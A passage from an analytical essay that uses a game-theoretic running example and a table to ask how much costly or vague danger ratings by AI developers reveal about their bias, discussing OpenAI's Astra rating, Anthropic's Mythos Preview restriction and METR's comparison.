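A rating that delays a launch or restricts sales isn't cheap talk, and people often take the developer's loss as a sign of sincerity. The running example can show how far they are right. Suppose a developer has a bias of 0.1, equally likely to be toward alarm or reassurance, and can choose between two messages. Suppose also that issuing a warning lowers its payoff by 0.05, as much as a precaution about 0.22 away from the one it wants would.

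| | Warning is free | Warning costs 0.05 | Warning brings a gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm-leaning developer starts to warn at | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reassurance-leaning developer starts to warn at | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Precaution after a warning | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Share of warnings from alarm-leaning developers | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Expected loss to the public | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

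When developers lose something by issuing a warning, both kinds warn less readily, so a warning is stronger evidence of danger. Alarm-leaning developers send a slightly larger share of these warnings than they do when warning carries no loss, so a warning is no better evidence that the developer has no wish to alarm people. The public as a whole does slightly worse, because developers no longer warn about some dangerous models that they would otherwise have warned about.

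The last column shows the case in which the publicity is worth more than the lost sales, as some critics think. In that case, the response to a warning should be milder, but still well above 0.5. The right response depends on the warning's net cost, which nobody outside the companies knows. OpenAI's rating of Astra delayed parts of the model's development for several weeks and then accompanied the launch of a flagship product. Anthropic probably lost more sales by keeping Mythos Preview from most customers, but the restriction also made the model famous.

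### What "cannot rule out" could mean

OpenAI's statement of 7 August might have expressed plain uncertainty or been a deliberately vague warning. The running example covers this case if the danger level is the probability that the developer's model is Critical, given the developer's evidence. When the question is yes or no and the loss is squared, the public's best response is that probability, so the arithmetic stays the same if every probability is equally likely beforehand.

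If "cannot rule out" meant only that the probability was above 5%, the public would have learned almost nothing from the statement, since the average probability would be 52.5% with it and 50% without it. If the words work like the free warning in the table above, the AI model is Critical in 74% of the cases in which a developer uses them. The words could have had a meaning like this in August, because OpenAI had placed its earlier models at High and so had evidently been willing to rule out Critical for them.

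OpenAI replaced its vague message with a precise one after 25 days, when it had run more tests. This fits uncertainty better than strategic vagueness, because a developer that gains from a vague message has no reason to make it precise. But OpenAI may have had a different motive by then, since it wanted to launch the model and its own rules required it to deal with the rating before the release.

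### How much the episodes reveal about lean

An observer learns little about which way a developer leans from seeing its warning confirmed. If "cannot rule out" works like the free warning, 60% of such statements come from alarm-leaning developers. If the AI model proves to be Critical, that share falls only to 57%, because both kinds of developer are usually right when they say it. If the AI model proves not to be Critical, the share rises to 69%. An observer who looked only at how often such statements came true would need about 200 of them to tell the two kinds of developer apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Large developers issue a handful a year, and in Astra's case the developer itself confirmed the warning.

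A developer's choices are more informative when its own rules leave it discretion, and in 2026 some of those choices were alarming and others reassuring. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when its policy didn't require it to, and in August it raised its rating of misalignment risk. Both choices count against a strong lean toward reassurance, unless the publicity or the appearance of candour was worth more to the company than the sales. It also read the CB-2 definition narrowly and kept itself below the research threshold, which counts against a strong lean toward alarm. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day and then gave the model the highest rating in its framework, but it decided that its own safeguards were good enough for a launch two days later. An unbiased company with the same evidence might have made each of these choices.

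To detect a lean, an outsider has to know what an unbiased judge would have said about the same model on the same evidence. Cotra's comment on the research threshold is the closest available substitute, because her organisation, METR, had seen the internal data. She put Anthropic above the threshold, whereas Anthropic had put itself below it in its September card. This is what one would expect if Anthropic leaned toward reassurance on that question. But she was judging later data and using her own reading of a disputed definition, and METR's estimate was very uncertain. In a fairer comparison, METR and Anthropic would each apply the same written threshold to the same month's data before seeing the other's answer.
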